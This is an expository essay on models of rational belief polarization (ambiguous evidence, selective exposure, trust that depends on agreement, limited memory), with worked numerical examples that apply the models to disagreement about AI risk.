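An expected rise of eight points is a much weaker prediction than Cohen's, since he could be fairly sure of a substantial change. The full requirement of value rules out predictions like Cohen's. If Haley were 90% sure that she would end up at least 90% confident of something, she would already have to be at least 81% confident of it.

Dorst avoids this by relaxing the requirement so that an update needs to have value only for decisions about the question the person cares about. For Haley, that question is how all the coins landed and how all the searches went. She does one search after another, each for a new coin, and after each search she forgets the letters but keeps her credence. Once she can no longer examine the string, she has no better guide than that credence, so she no longer doubts that she should keep it. This removes the ambiguity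 from that search, and the next search has value for her again.

With enough searches, Haley can predict with as much confidence as we like that she will become almost certain that more than half of the coins landed heads. In a typical run of 100 searches, she finds a word in 25 strings and misses one in 25, and the other 50 have none. Her credences then imply about 58 heads, and she should be about 97% confident that there were more than 50, up from just under 50% at the start. If Thomas does the same puzzles with the rule reversed, so that a word means tails, he becomes just as confident that most coins landed tails. Learning that they disagree hardly changes either one's opinion, because both expected it. They could reduce the disagreement by telling each other which words they found, but this takes time and a good memory.

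Haley knows from the start that she will end up nearly certain and that she will be wrong about half the time. If she could commit to ignoring the searches when asked whether most coins landed heads, she would. But after each search, she expects the next one to make her more accurate. Dorst accepts that this is a kind of tragedy, because each step seems worth taking but together they lead to an outcome she would not have chosen.

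His defence is that if Haley cares only about how the coins landed, nobody can fault her for a step that she expects to make her more accurate about them. He also conjectures that the result would be blocked if updates had to be valuable for the question of which opinions are rational, as well as for the question about the coins. Someone who understands the whole series seems to have good reason to care which opinions are rational, because the answer determines how far she can rely on her own conclusions. The theorem is therefore a better defence of each step than of her final opinion.

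### What happened when people tried it

Dorst recruited 250 English speakers online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant saw evidence about four coin tosses. In the ambiguous condition, the evidence was a word search. A word meant heads for half of this group, as for Haley, and tails for the other half, as for Thomas. In the control condition, participants saw a marble drawn from an urn. For half of them, the urn held one black marble and one of another colour if the coin had landed heads, and no black marbles if tails. For the other half, heads and tails were reversed. Drawing a black marble proves that the urn contained one. Drawing a marble of another colour should lower the credence that the urn contains a black one from 1/2 to 1/3, by the same calculation as in the standard treatment of the word search, but without the self-doubt.

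| Average final credence in heads | Word or black marble means heads | Word or black marble means tails | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word searches | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 |

The gap was significantly larger for word searches, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 23 points for the difference between the two gaps. In the word-search condition, the gap was a large 1.58 standard deviations when measured on each participant's average over the four tosses, and 0.70 when measured on single answers.

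People polarized in a way that an experimenter could predict, but it is less clear that they did so for the reason in the model. They may just have lowered their confidence too little after failing to find a word. When there was no word, participants ended up about 50% confident that there was one, but under the model they should have been 1/3 confident. The marble condition is evidence against a general tendency to underreact to weak evidence, but participants there knew the exact odds. In the word searches, they had to guess how good they were at finding words. Someone who expects to find only one in ten of the words that exist should drop only from 50% to 47% after a failure. If participants underestimated their ability in this way, their average confidence would rise even without ambiguity.

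A more direct test of the mechanism failed. The model implies that people who find no word should be more confident that one exists when they have missed one than when there is none, and Dorst preregistered this prediction. Among participants who said they had found nothing, average confidence was 42.0% when there was a word and 39.0% when there was not, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.13). Dorst points out that people's reports of finding a word were unreliable, since 39% of those who claimed to have found one were less than 95% confident that it existed. When he counted only people who reported 100% confidence as having found a word, the averages for the rest were 52.3% and 44.6%, a significant difference.

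But he had not planned that analysis, and it could produce a difference by itself. Under it, anyone who found a word but cautiously answered 95% counts as having missed it, which raises the average for strings with a word. The experiment is good evidence that word searches polarize people, but it only weakly supports the claim that people respond rationally to words they have missed.

### Looking for flaws and hearing one side

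Searching an argument for a flaw resembles searching a string for a word. Finding a flaw provides "clear evidence that undermines the study", Dorst told MIT News' *How do reasonable people disagree?*, whereas finding none can leave you unsure how to interpret that. This ambiguity separates his account from Kelly's defence of scrutinising unwelcome evidence harder, because it means the expected gains and losses in confidence from such a search no longer have to cancel.

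In one of Dorst's examples, a reader who is 25% confident that guns increase safety examines a study that supports this claim. The study has an even chance of containing a flaw. The claim is 20% likely to be true if the study is flawed and 30% likely if it is not. If the reader finds a flaw, their credence falls to 20%. If there is a flaw but they miss it, the rational credence is about 23%, and if there is no flaw, it is about 27%. The reader's average credence after a search is 24.2%, so each search should lower it by less than a percentage point on average.

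Dorst then ran simulations in which two groups started out 50% confident in a claim. At each step, the simulated people chose between two studies and examined the one they expected to improve their accuracy more. One group was better at finding flaws in studies that opposed the claim, and the other in studies that supported it. People expect to learn more from looking for flaws they are good at finding, so each group tended to pick the kind of study it was better at criticizing. With 100 people in each group, average confidence ended at about 60% in one and 39% in the other. The gap grew when Dorst made the groups' skills more different.

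This assumes that the groups already differ in skill. To explain how a newcomer with no opinion might start to drift, he adds a model of group discussion in which people hear arguments for one side without examining them closely. The model assumes that people recognise good arguments more easily than bad ones. Suppose a listener is 50% confident that the next argument will be good. Hearing a good one might raise this to 90%, and hearing a bad one might lower it only to 40%, so on average the listener ends up 65% confident that the argument was good. If the claim is 60% likely given a good argument and 40% likely given a bad one, the listener's average credence in the claim rises from 50% to 53%. After 100 random arguments each, groups that heard opposite sides ended with average credences of 65% and 33%. When listeners examined every argument and always found any flaw, the ambiguity and the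 drift both disappeared.

The size of these gaps depends on numbers Dorst chose, such as how far a single argument can move someone, so we can't infer from the simulations how much real polarization works this way. But he cites experiments that fit the account. In them, telling people to be unbiased did not stop them from favouring evidence for their own side, but getting them to scrutinise both sides equally did.

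### Storing the interpretation and forgetting the signal

In Dorst's model, Haley forgets the letters but loses nothing relevant to her opinion about the coins. Fryer, Harms and Jackson's model of double updating depends on a more damaging kind of forgetting. The world is in one of two states, A or B. Some signals clearly favour A, some clearly favour B, and others are unclear. The unclear signals are equally common in both states, so in the long run people should ignore them. Instead, people in the model interpret each unclear signal as favouring whichever state they currently think more likely, remember it that way and forget that it was unclear.

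Fryer and colleagues give an example in which a clear signal doubles the odds of the state it favours. Two people see the same eight signals. Three clearly favour A, one clearly favours B, three are unclear and one is blank. One person starts at 75% on A and the other at 25%:

| | Starts at 75% | Starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring unclear signals | 92% | 57% |
| Storing interpretations | 99% | 14% |

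The first person remembers six signals for A and one for B, while the second remembers three for A and four for B. If both had ignored the unclear signals, they would have moved in the same direction. When enough signals are unclear, there is a positive probability that such people will become certain of opposite conclusions, even though the clear signals alone would have led them both to the truth.

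Fryer and colleagues call this bounded rationality, meaning reasoning that is sensible only given limits such as a poor memory. Someone who must act at once on an unclear signal benefits from interpreting it, but makes a mistake by counting that interpretation again later as if the signal had been clear. In an earlier draft, Fryer and colleagues describe this habit as approximately optimal for people who have to interpret unclear signals and care much less about the future than the present. Even the relaxed form of Dorst's requirement of value excludes the habit, because people who have it lose information about the question on which they polarize.

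In an online study, Fryer and colleagues also showed more than 600 people a series of summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty, and asked them to rate which side each summary supported. Ratings differed by 0.8 standard deviations between people at opposite extremes of prior opinion. More than half of the participants moved further from the average belief on at least one of the two topics. This is weak evidence of polarization, because if answers had changed at random, about three quarters of the people who changed both answers would have moved further from the average on at least one. The spread of opinion is a more informative measure, and it increased significantly on climate change but not on the death penalty. As in the experiments that followed Lord and colleagues, the evidence for biased ratings is much stronger than the evidence for polarization.

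### What the model requires of arguments about AI risk

Suppose a researcher who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% takes a job at an AI safety organization and expects her estimate to be 30% in two years. On the standard Bayesian view, this expectation is irrational unless she raises her estimate immediately. On Dorst's model, it could be rational, but only if the arguments she will encounter resemble the word searches in several ways.

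Finding a flaw would have to be clear evidence. When somebody points out that P?A?ET can be PLANET, everyone agrees. Flaws in arguments about AI are rarely so plain. Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence to perpetual motion. A sceptic might object that the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but no known law of nature rules out control. A defender could reply that the comparison was never meant to depend on such a law. If people should also be unsure whether they have found a flaw, then finding one and finding none differ less in clarity, and there is less reason to expect a drift.

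For ambiguous evidence to explain the split over AI risk, people who find no flaw in an argument would have to be rationally unsure whether it has one, yet still trust it less when it does. The first condition is plausible, because nobody gets feedback that would teach them how often they miss flaws. The second is a prediction that failed in its preregistered form, even for simple word puzzles. Researchers could test it on AI arguments by planting errors in some of them and checking whether readers who miss the errors trust those arguments less than sound ones.

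The camps would also need to differ in skill, with sceptics better at finding flaws in arguments for catastrophe and concerned people better at finding flaws in reassurances. This seems likely, since each camp has practised answering the other.

Finally, people's overall estimates would have to rest on many more small judgements than they can remember or exchange. Otherwise, sharing the flaws they had found should bring them closer together. Yet the specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed after months of discussion. Dorst's model is consistent with this if their opinions depended on hundreds of earlier judgements that nobody wrote down. If their opinions depended mainly on a few arguments that both groups discussed at length, the flaws that one group saw in those arguments were evidently not clear to the other.

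## Selective exposure by rational inquirers

People on opposite sides of a dispute tend to read different things. Psychologists call it selective exposure when people's existing beliefs affect which sources they choose. In a 1985 article in *The Journal of Politics*, Calvert showed that people who only want to make good decisions should sometimes choose sources this way, even when biased advice is no easier to get than other advice and they don't enjoy it for its own sake. Selective exposure therefore need not be a way of avoiding unwelcome news.

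### Why a like-minded source can be more useful

Laura has to guess whether L or R is true, and she is 80% confident of L. She can consult one of two sources, and she knows how both work. The L-leaning source always reports "L" when L is true, but when R is true it reports "R" only half the time. The R-leaning source has the same bias toward R.

| Source | Report | Probability of this report, for Laura | Her credence in L afterwards | Her guess |
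|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-leaning | "L" | 90% | 89% | L |
| L-leaning | "R" | 10% | 0% | R |
| R-leaning | "L" | 40% | 100% | L |
| R-leaning | "R" | 60% | 67% | L |

With the L-leaning source, Laura guesses wrong only if R is true and the source fails to report it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Her chance of being right rises from 80% to 90%. The R-leaning source wouldn't improve her accuracy, because she would still guess L even if it reported "R". So she picks the L-leaning source, and 90% of the time she ends up more confident in L than before. Her beliefs still satisfy the martingale property, since her expected confidence in L after the report is 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 0%, or 80%.

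Ravi is only 20% confident of L, and he picks the R-leaning source for the same reason. Whichever answer is true, one of them will hear what they expected, and the other has an even chance of doing so. Half the time, then, both hear what they expected, and the gap between them grows from 60 percentage points to 78. The rest of the time, one of them learns the truth, and they end up 11 points apart, both favoring the true answer.

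This isn't belief polarization in the strict sense, because Laura and Ravi have seen different evidence. If they exchange reports after their beliefs diverge, his "R" halves Laura's odds on L and her "L" doubles Ravi's, so Laura returns to 80% and Ravi to 20%.

Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, explains the preference in terms of thresholds. Someone strongly inclined towards one action needs strong evidence to change course, so an adviser who recommends the alternative on slight grounds is of little use. A like-minded adviser's dissent is worth hearing because that adviser would also need strong evidence to recommend the alternative. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser, such as a hawk who argues against a war, can alert a leader to dangers that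 a neutral adviser could not.

### When attention is costly

If reports were free and independent, Laura could read only the L-leaning source and still discover her mistake, as long as she kept reading. When R is true, each report has an even chance of revealing it, so after five reports the chance that she still believes L is only 1 in 32.

She may have good reason to stop. Her first report improves her chance of guessing correctly by 10 percentage points. If it is "L", a second would add 5.6 points, and if that is also "L", a third would add only 2.9. If a gain of less than 4 points isn't worth the effort of reading a report, she should stop after two "L" reports, with a credence of 94% in L. When R is true, she has a one in four chance of stopping there with the wrong answer.

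Che and Mierendorff (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, work out what someone should do who can divide their attention between two such sources from moment to moment and stop at any time. If information is moderately costly, people who are nearly certain read nothing, and everyone else who leans one way reads the source that leans with them. As long as nothing contradicts them, their confidence climbs until it reaches a level at which further reading isn't worth the cost. For someone whose view is false, Bayes' rule gives the chance of getting that far without correction:

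P(no correction | view is false) = starting odds / stopping odds

Both are the odds the person gives to the false view. Someone who starts at 80% and stops at 95% goes from odds of 4 to odds of 19, so the chance is 4/19, or 21%. For someone who starts at 90% and stops at 95%, it is 47%.

This changes for people nearer the middle when information is easier to get. In a two-report example from Che and Mierendorff, each source reveals the truth 85% of the time when the truth goes against its leaning, and reading a report is as bad for the reader as losing 6.25 percentage points of accuracy. Someone who is 70% confident of L should start with the R-leaning source. It has a 60% chance of reporting "L", which would settle the question. If it reports "R", their credence in L drops to 26%, and they read the same source again, which now leans their way. They end up right 98.4% of the time after an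 average of 1.4 reports, compared with 95.5% after one report from the L-leaning source, a gain just large enough to justify the extra reading.

With no limit on the number of reports, these moderates read the other side until they are completely undecided. They then divide their attention equally until one source settles the question, so all of them eventually learn the truth. Among people who started out more confident and read their own side, some learn the truth from a report that contradicts them. The others stop reading while still fairly confident, some of the right answer and some of the wrong one. The model therefore explains lasting disagreement among people who already leaned strongly one way, but not how they came to lean that way.

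*Inattention and belief polarization* (Nimark and Sundaresan, 2019) shows that two clusters can also form among people who start out identical. In its model, people choose signals that are likely to reinforce what they already believe, so chance differences in early signals can lead them to choose different signals later. They also choose less informative signals as they become more certain, and those who become certain enough choose signals that carry no information. This complacency depends partly on how the model measures the attention a signal requires. It holds throughout if the measure is the signal's capacity to inform, but not if it is the amount of uncertainty the signal removes.

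People with the same beliefs may also ask different questions because they have different alternatives. Suppose a new policy is equally likely to be worth 0, 5 or 10, so everyone expects it to be worth 5. Someone whose present situation is worth 8 needs to know only whether the policy is worth 10, while someone whose situation is worth 2 needs to know only whether the policy is worth 0. If the policy is actually worth 5, both learn that the answer is no. The first person now expects it to be worth 2.5 and the second 7.5, so both moved away from the truth. *The Status Quo and Belief Polarization of Inattentive Agents* (Novák, Matveenko and Ravaioli, 2024) develops a general model of this kind and reports a laboratory experiment in which people acquired information as the model predicts and their beliefs systematically polarized.

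Errors can also last when someone gives up on an option after one bad experience. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that 70% or only 30% of alignment papers are worth reading. The first one she tries is a waste of time. Her credence in the higher figure falls to 30%, and the chance that the next paper will be worthwhile falls from 50% to 42%. If she has better uses for her time, she stops, and if the higher figure is correct, she will never find out. If she had started with a good paper from a mostly useless field, she would have read on and soon noticed her mistake. Errors that make an option look worse than it is therefore last longer than errors that make it look better. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. The engineer has reasoned correctly throughout, and she may know that her sample was small.

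### Whether people choose sources this way

In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) tested the theory in a laboratory with 344 participants. Participants guessed the colour of a ball from an urn in which 70%, 75% or 80% of the balls were the same colour. They could first consult one of two computerized advisers, and they knew exactly how often each adviser would give each report.

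In half of the main problems, the advisers sometimes gave false reports, as Laura's sources do, and the adviser that leaned towards the more common colour was the better choice. In the other half, the advisers never gave a false report but sometimes gave none. One revealed green balls 70% of the time and orange balls 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. If 80% of the balls are green, a sensible person guesses green unless an adviser reveals an orange ball. They are wrong 14% of the time with the adviser that mostly reveals green, but only 6% of the time with the one that mostly reveals orange. So when sources are biased only in what they leave out, it is rational to consult the one that leans towards the less likely answer.

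Participants chose the better adviser 64% of the time when advisers could give false reports, but only 52% of the time when advisers could stay silent. In control problems where one adviser was plainly more informative, they chose it 89% of the time, so they understood the task.

Charness and colleagues could match 71% of participants to a consistent rule, allowing for two deviations in 12 choices. Of these, 35% chose optimally. Another 35%, or about a quarter of all participants, sought confirmation by choosing the adviser that leaned towards the more likely colour, whether or not this helped them. Another 17% of those matched to a rule chose the adviser that leaned the other way, and 13% tried to maximize their chance of a conclusive report. The confirmation seekers achieved 41% of the possible improvement in accuracy, while those who chose optimally achieved 91%. From guesses that participants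 made with advisers they had not chosen, Charness and colleagues estimate that better choices of adviser would have raised the confirmation seekers' share to 77%.

Nobody in this experiment had a reason to hope that the ball was green, so motivated reasoning can't explain the result. Many participants defended their rule as a good strategy, and those who did worse on tests of reasoning were more likely to follow a poor one. In the version published in 2021, Charness and colleagues again report strong evidence of confirmation seeking, and some evidence of its opposite. When people in a real dispute read mostly their own side, they may be choosing as Laura does or following a rule that leads to the same choice. We can distinguish these explanations only in cases where, under the theory, people should read the other side.

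### Failing to correct for the choice

A person can choose a biased source and still interpret its reports correctly. Laura moves only to 89% because she knows that the L-leaning source often reports "L" even when R is true.

Suppose a laboratory runs ten independent tests on an AI model, and three reveal a fault while seven do not. Each test has a 60% chance of revealing a fault if advanced AI will be hard to control and a 30% chance if it will not. Two readers each start with a credence of 25% that it will be hard to control. One reads a newsletter that reports only faults, and the other a newsletter that reports only clean results. Both know that there were ten tests.

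| | Reader who sees three faults | Reader who sees seven clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Infers what the newsletter left out | 5% | 5% |
| Counts only the results in the newsletter | 73% | 0.7% |

Despite choosing opposite newsletters, the two readers agree exactly if both infer what is missing, but the same ten tests leave them 72 percentage points apart if they don't. The choice of newsletter may be reasonable in either case, and the whole gap comes from not correcting for it.

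This failure is common. Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* studied what people believe when a source selects information by how well it fits what the audience already believes. A substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and treated its average as the average of all the information.

Outside the laboratory, readers seldom know how many tests were run, so it is harder to correct for missing results. A careful reader may be unable to infer those results and should then stay closer to their prior. A large change in belief based on the visible results alone is unjustified, whatever the reader's reason for choosing the source.

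### Reading and careers in AI safety

Alignment papers often describe ways AI systems deceive or escape control, while papers on machine-learning engineering mostly describe how to make systems work better. Someone who reads mainly one kind sees a different sample of what AI does from someone who reads mainly the other.

Suen's point about thresholds gives each camp a reason to ignore the other's routine output. Consider a sceptic who puts the chance that the danger is real at 1% and would take up safety work at 10%. A warning would need a likelihood ratio of 11 to raise the sceptic's estimate that far. An essayist who always warns when the danger is real, and half the time when it isn't, can raise it only to 2%. An engineer who warns half the time when the danger is real, and 2% of the time when it isn't, could raise it to 20%. The sceptic should therefore read the engineer, but should expect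 a 97.5% chance of finding no warning, which would lower the estimate to 0.5%. A concerned researcher at 30% who would leave the field only below 10% has a similar reason to ignore people who offer reassurance whatever happens.

This argument applies to sources that raise false alarms or give false reassurance. If alignment researchers report real faults accurately but leave out the tests that found none, they are more like the advisers who never gave a false report. A sceptic should then read them before anyone else, because they are the most likely to find evidence that would change the sceptic's mind.

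Much of what people read, though, comes with their job, and they may have chosen that job because of what they already believed. Suppose a group of young researchers' estimates form a bell curve in log-odds, centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 1.5, and everyone above 20% goes into safety work. About 15% of the group would do so. Before any of them had read a paper at work, their median estimate would be 31%, compared with 4% for the rest. Real career choices also depend on talent, pay and chance, so selection alone would probably produce a smaller gap.

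A job then makes one kind of reading easier than the other. An engineer who spends all day on training methods has to give up an evening to read about deceptive models, and what they learn may not affect any decision at work. Their colleagues also pass on more material about training methods. *Rationally Inattentive Echo Chambers* (2021) models people who can learn either from primary sources or second-hand from their peers. In its symmetric case, with two equally large types of people, echo chambers are the only equilibrium when the society is large, attention is limited and people are not very visible to one another.

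In the 2022 tournament, 44% of the experts, across all fields of risk, had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with only 11% of the superforecasters. Different reading could therefore account for some of the gap between the two groups' estimates. But months of discussion barely narrowed that gap, so different reading can account for most of it only if the groups could not pass on in that time what they had learned over years.

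Researchers could separate selection from the effects of reading by asking students for their estimates of AI risk before they choose a field, and again several years later. If selection explains the gap, future safety researchers should already give much higher estimates as students. If reading explains it, the gap should be small at first and grow once they start work.

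## Trust that depends on agreement

Laura and Ravi knew exactly how their sources were biased. Most people have to work out how far to trust a source, and one of their few clues is whether it seems to be right about other things. They judge that by what they already believe, so they tend to trust people who agree with them. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) shows that this habit can permanently split a group of scientists, even if they all want the truth, report honestly and see the same data.

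Their example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors believe the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics, and they cite animal studies. Most physicians attribute the lingering symptoms to earlier damage or other illnesses, and they cite trials in which long courses of antibiotics did not help. Both sides want to help the same patients and can read the same articles. But the doctors who believe the infection persists are regarded as quacks by the other side, and they suspect that industry money has corrupted their critics.

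### How the model works

In the model, treatment A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Treatment B succeeds either slightly more often or slightly less often. In fact it is better, but the scientists start with random credences about that. Each round has three steps:

1. Scientists whose credence in B is above 50% try it a fixed number of times. The rest use A, which teaches them nothing new.
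2. All of them share their results with everyone.
3. Each scientist updates on every result, but gives a colleague's result less weight the further that colleague's credence is from their own.

For the third step, O'Connor and Weatherall use a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence. Let H be the claim that B is better. If Ian reports a result E and Jill is not sure that it really occurred, then

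new P(H) = P(H | E) × P_new(E) + P(H | not-E) × (1 − P_new(E))

where P_new(E) is her credence in E after hearing Ian's report. The model sets this to

P_new(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

Here d is the distance between Ian's and Jill's credences in H, and m is a mistrust factor. Putting the second formula into the first gives

new P(H) = P(H) + (1 − min(1, d × m)) × (P(H | E) − P(H))

So Jill moves only part of the way she would if she trusted Ian completely. Once d × m reaches 1, she doesn't move at all.

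Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. Ian, who is 60% confident that B is better, tries it ten times and has seven successes. The likelihood ratio is 1.5⁴, or about 5, which takes him to 88%. With full trust in his result, Jill would go from 30% to 68%. If m is 2, the initial distance of 0.3 between them means she moves only 40% of the way, to 45%. They both moved towards the truth, but they are now 43 points apart instead of 30, so she will give his next result 14% of its proper weight.

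Jill's new credence depends on where she started and on how mistrustful she is:

| Mistrust factor m | Distance at which she ignores Ian | Jill, starting at 30% | Jill, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 68% | 56% |
| 1 | 100 points | 57% | 42% |
| 2 | 50 points | 45% | 27%, and now ignores him |
| 3 | 33 points | 34%, and now ignores him | 20%, ignored him from the start |

If Jill ignores Ian and her confidence in B is below 50%, she never tries B herself, so only a colleague with a view between theirs could still persuade her.

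### How often lasting camps form

O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with groups of 2 to 20 scientists and values of m from 0 to 3. With no mistrust (m = 0), every group reached a consensus, usually on B. At m = 1, every group still reached a consensus but took two or three times as long on average. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) likewise finds that discounting good evidence delays a correct consensus.

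Lasting camps become possible as soon as m is above 1. At 1.1, someone at 4% ignores someone at 99%. Camps become more common as m rises, and at high values they form in almost every run, even if B is much better than A. More mistrust also leaves more scientists with the wrong answer. Over all settings, half of the runs ended in camps, 40% in agreement on B and 10% in agreement on A. These shares depend heavily on which settings the simulations covered, and a run counts as ending in camps even if only one scientist holds out.

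In a second version of the model, d × m has no cap, so Jill treats a result from a sufficiently distant colleague as evidence for the opposite. Suppose Jill is at 27% and Ian is at 88% when he reports another seven successes out of ten. Ignoring the report would leave her at 27%, but treating it as evidence for the opposite lowers her to 23%. This one report can't take her any lower, because at worst she becomes certain that he made it up.

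Ignoring distant colleagues produces persistent disagreement, while reversing their evidence produces belief polarization, with one camp's credences above 99% and the other's below 1%. Reversing evidence also needs a stronger justification than ignoring it. Jill can ignore Ian's reports if she thinks they carry no information, but to reverse them she has to think he is more likely to report a success if B is worse. Cook and Lewandowsky's American participants who distrusted climate scientists may have thought something like this, but it is an odd thing to believe about an honest colleague.

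### When distrust is justified

O'Connor and Weatherall call their rule justifiable but don't claim it is fully rational. The best argument for it is that a source that keeps contradicting something you have good reason to believe is probably unreliable, so you should revise your trust in the source together with your belief.

Suppose a concerned person is 90% sure that a laboratory's AI models are dangerous and a sceptic is only 10% sure. Both are 80% sure that the laboratory is honest. If it is honest, each of its announcements has an independent 80% chance of being right. If it is dishonest, it always announces that the models are safe. It then announces again and again that they are safe:

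| Announcements | Concerned person: models dangerous | Concerned person: laboratory honest | Sceptic: models dangerous | Sceptic: laboratory honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 79% | 51% | 4.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 19% | 3.6% | 65% |
| 10 | 86% | 4% | 7% | 28% |

The first few announcements reassure the concerned person a little. By the tenth, the perfect record looks suspicious, because even an honest laboratory should have raised an alarm by then, if only by mistake. The concerned person almost stops believing the laboratory, and their estimate returns most of the way to 90%. These updates follow from Bayes' rule, so it can be rational to disregard a source because it keeps disagreeing with you.

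People seem to revise their trust this way. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that participants judged a source less reliable when it made an unexpected claim. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a model of joint updating on a language model, and the language model's trust moved in the predicted direction in 86% of 712 measured changes.

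The two people in the table come to disagree about the laboratory, but their beliefs about the danger never move in opposite directions. They started with the same trust in the laboratory, so the whole record has the same likelihood ratio for both. Joint updating can therefore justify distrust, but it cannot polarize people who at first differ only in their view of the hypothesis.

In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter (2021) reach the same conclusion for sources that are either always right or guess at random. In their model, a single report can push two people in opposite directions on the source's reliability, but never on the hypothesis. Conflicting reports from two sources can polarize people on the hypothesis too, if they initially trusted the sources differently.

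In their example, Alice starts out 75% confident in the hypothesis and gives the first source a 60% chance of being reliable and the second 40%. Bob starts out 25% confident and gives the sources 40% and 60%. An unreliable source reports in favour of the hypothesis 40% of the time. When the first source supports the hypothesis and the second opposes it, Alice rises to 87% and Bob falls to 20%. If both had started at 50%, they would have ended at 69% and 43%, so the difference in trust is enough to make them diverge. But if Alice had started at 25% and Bob at 75%, the same reports would have brought them closer together. For a whole population to polarize, trust has to correlate with opinion from the start, just as the auxiliary beliefs did in the example of the repaired faults.

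### Simulated groups that almost always split

Some simulations seem to show that polarization requires much less. *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson 2020) describes Laputa, a program Olsson developed with Staffan Angere. Its simulated people tell each other "p" or "not-p" without giving reasons. They update both their credence in p and their trust in each source, where trust is the probability t they assign to the source being right. A report of p multiplies the odds on p by t/(1 − t), so a report from a source they trust less than 50% counts as evidence for the opposite.

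In Olsson's earlier simulations, people who trusted each other and told the truth nearly all came to agree. Groups polarized when people trusted sources that misled them or distrusted sources that told the truth. In *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) used the program to simulate 285 kinds of group. All of them polarized to some degree, and most polarized completely.

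In Olsson's simplest case, Mary is 75% confident that p is true and John is 25% confident. Both think a certain source is as likely to be wrong as right, and the source tells them "p" over and over. The first report doesn't change either person's confidence in p. But once the source has repeated it, Mary becomes more confident of p and John more confident of not-p, even though they started with the same trust in the source.

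By the argument about the laboratory, this should be impossible for people who follow Bayes' rule. The explanation is that Laputa treats the truth of p and the reliability of the source as independent at every step, but after the first report they no longer are. Mary should now think it likely that p is true and the source is good, or that p is false and the source is bad. Further reports of "p" fit both possibilities equally well. To see the difference, suppose for simplicity that the source is right either 80% or 20% of the time, and that John and Mary think these equally likely:

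| Reports of "p" | Mary, Laputa's rule | John, Laputa's rule | Mary, exact Bayes | John, exact Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 75% | 25% |

Under Laputa's rule, Mary trusts the source more because she believes p, and then believes p more because she trusts the source. She counts the original support for her belief twice, which is the mistake Lord and colleagues attributed to their students. Pallavicini and colleagues checked for another kind of double counting, in which people repeat a message without having learned anything new. Preventing it did not stop the polarization, but the false assumption of independence was still in place.

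This mistake explains only part of the polarization in Laputa. Groups still split, though more slowly, when Pallavicini and colleagues switched off trust updating. Olsson attributes this to differences in initial trust, which are enough to split a group even under exact Bayesian updating. If Mary's initial trust is 54% and John's is 46%, a single report of "p" correctly takes her to 78% and him to 22%.

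Pallavicini and colleagues argue that people who disagree with someone who seems equally careful should also trust their own inquiries less, and they suspect that the model leaves this out. Olsson answers that his groups polarized even when nobody made any inquiries, so trusting those inquiries less would have changed nothing. This rules out their specific fix, but not the broader idea that disagreement should make people less sure of whatever they believe.

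### What is wrong with discounting data by opinion

The argument from joint updating is also weaker for O'Connor and Weatherall's scientists than for people who hear only assertions. Ian gives Jill data, and seven successes out of ten are the same evidence whoever reports them. She could examine his records or repeat his trial, and then his opinion of B would hardly matter.

His opinion is also not independent evidence about his reliability. He is at 88% largely because of the result he has just shared with her. She has already discounted that result, so when she discounts his next one because he believed the first, she counts their disagreement against his evidence twice.

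The rule also makes Jill's credence depend on the order in which she hears things. Suppose m is 2, her credence is 30%, and she hears from two colleagues who are both at 60%. One reports seven successes out of ten and the other three. These results cancel exactly, so she should stay at 30%. But she ends up at 23% if she hears the good result first and at 29% if she hears the bad one first, because the good result moves her closer to her colleagues and she then gives the bad one more weight. O'Connor and Weatherall point out that any single update under their rule could come from Bayes' rule, given suitable beliefs about when Ian would share a result, but no fixed set of such beliefs can produce a series of updates that depends on their order.

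Distrust is useful when some sources really do mislead. O'Connor and Weatherall mention the research committee that tobacco companies set up in 1954, and a model by Holman and Bruner in which scientists do better if they can learn to discount a biased colleague. The scientists in that model judge a colleague by whether the results are plausible, not by what the colleague believes. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest it is safer to check whether a source's results keep differing from those of most other sources. Where outcomes are known, people can also check a source's record directly. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares judging sources by outcomes with judging them by expectations, and shows in simulations that even otherwise ideal reasoners do worse when they misjudge the quality of their evidence.

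### Keeping the reasons that fit

People can also split without distrust if they cannot remember everything they hear. Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018), in *Rational social and political polarization*, simulated groups of 50 people discussing one claim. There were 500 possible reasons for or against it, each with a fixed weight, and each person could remember seven. At each step, one person shared a reason with everyone, and people whose memories were full had to forget one.

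Groups whose members forgot reasons at random, or always forgot the weakest, came to agree. In other groups, members followed a "coherence-minded" rule. They added up all eight reasons, saw which side the total favoured, and forgot the weakest reason on the other side. Only 45 of 1,000 such groups ever agreed on the claim, and none of 1,000 did when members also kept receiving new reasons from outside the group. Even when members could remember 50 of 100 possible reasons, 68% of groups still split, or 82% with outside reasons.

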